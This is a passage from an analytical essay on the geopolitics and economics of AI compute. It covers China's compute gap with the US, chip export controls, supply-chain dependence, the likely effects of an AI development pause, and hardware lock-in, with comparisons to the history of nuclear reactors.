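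Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, compared Huawei's campus with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. They counted cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that the campus has about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type. One 910C does about three-quarters of the work of an Nvidia H100, while Nvidia's newer chips do about two and a half times the work of an H100. In total, the campus has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

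The estimate of 81,000 for Horinger is uncertain, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000, or roughly 3–12% of Colossus 2. Two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger. The world record was almost exactly 81,000 in August 2024, so China's big sites are a little over two years behind on this measure. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 in early 2028. If the record kept doubling every seven months until then, the gap would grow from 14-fold to about 35-fold.

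Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's weakness in chips to American export controls. Researchers disagree about how far Huawei is behind Nvidia. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly 25 times less compute than Nvidia. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, says that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's output, which implies a gap of over 200-fold without that increase. China is catching up in one component, the fast memory that feeds data to AI chips. Epoch AI expects the memory gap to narrow from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, when the performance of Huawei's own chips becomes more of a limit.

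The controls now cover access to compute as well as the sale of chips. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires an American licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had used data centres abroad to get round the ban on buying the chips, so the rule removes the option on which the eight-week example relies. Some chips still reach China. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth through Malaysia.

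A single U.S. decision could also shrink the gap quickly. CFR calculates that if the United States allowed China to buy three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. This suggests that China is behind because it lacks access to chips, rather than because it made a wrong choice early on that it now can't undo.

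The compute gap has not produced an equal gap in models. Everlyn and colleagues place China at the frontier of AI model development, and the open-weight models they praise, GLM and Kimi, are Chinese. A country can therefore be far behind in compute and still have good AI. It will probably have less of it, because serving many users takes chips even when the model is free to download.

No country can make itself fully independent by building early. Neither having company headquarters nor hosting production gives a government control on its own. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, and distinguishes where a company has its headquarters from where production happens. Swiss companies are linked to nine positions in the chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam has one position through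 its companies and four on its territory, including the final assembly and testing of chips.

The United States has the same problem. American chipmakers spend $27 billion a year on equipment and materials, according to an industry study reported in *US chipmakers rely more on overseas production than supplier data suggests* (Liang and Wang, 2026). Companies based in the United States, Europe or Japan supply 95% of this, but only 68% comes from factories there. More than 5% originates in China, which also has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking needs, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). *No Gas, No Chips* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls self-sufficiency in chips unrealistic and recommends second suppliers and reserves of key minerals.

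Countries that imported reactors had similar worries about enriched fuel. Chip importers need a steadier relationship with their suppliers, because a reactor can run for a year or more on the fuel it has, and its operator can store more, while a fleet of chips goes out of date within a few years. A country that relies on imported AI is therefore safer with several suppliers and some compute at home than with its own fleet of chips from one foreign chipmaker.

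### If the world slows down

A pause in one small country has almost no effect on prices elsewhere, but a pause in the United States could, because it has about half of the data-centre capacity that Everlyn and colleagues count worldwide. A US pause would leave developers with less compute for research, reduce competition, and leave chipmakers with fewer customers to pay for the next generation of chips.

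Suppose such a pause slowed the yearly fall in prices from 13-fold to 4.7-fold for everyone. AI would then cost 2.8 times as much as it otherwise would have after one year and 7.7 times as much after two, which is far worse than a 50% penalty in one country. The delay would be more modest, with each year of slowdown putting prices almost five months behind, as long as the old pace returned afterwards.

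The history of nuclear power is a reason to doubt that AI progress would return to its old pace after a slump. When reactor orders dried up in one country after another, few vendors still had customers. AI seems less exposed, since its methods are in published papers and open models and are known by people who can work anywhere. But only a handful of companies can make the most advanced chips, and if their orders disappeared, they might well postpone their next factories. The effect of a long slump in AI demand on chip progress is untested.

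People who fear AI more than they fear missing out on it see a slowdown more favorably. An article in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, argues that AI could cause irreversible catastrophe, and that even a small chance of this justifies acting early. A delay of several months might therefore be worth even a small reduction in that risk. But a pause that only moves construction to another country would hardly reduce the risk.

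### Dependence on one kind of chip

AI may also have a version of the light-water reactor, which power utilities inherited from the Navy's submarines. In the 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the existing chips and software, and not because it is better than its rivals. Hooker's main example is the neural network, the kind of model behind today's AI. Researchers had worked out the basic methods by the end of the 1980s, but the approach took off only around 2012, when they ran large networks on graphics chips developed for video games.

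Software helps the leading chip keep its lead. Most AI developers know CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips, and each new program written for it makes those chips more useful to the next buyer. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least a few years when they can get them. They can train models on Chinese chips when they have to, at extra cost. This is close to the mechanism Robin Cowan described for reactors.

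The hold is far from complete, though. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 were equivalent to 2 million H100s, twice as much as in the previous quarter. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that the owner of a promising technology would support it through its early years, and Google did so because it had enough money and a large use for its own chip. A protected market helps Huawei's chips survive, as government support helped Canada's heavy-water reactors survive.

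Companies that replace their AI chips every few years can also reconsider their choice each time, whereas a utility that chose the wrong reactor had to live with it for decades. Software and engineers' habits last longer than the chips, so switching still takes some work. A deeper lock-in, to one family of models, would be harder to notice. If today's chips favour one family, researchers will put most of their effort into it, and nobody will know what a different one could have done with the same attention, as with molten-salt reactors.
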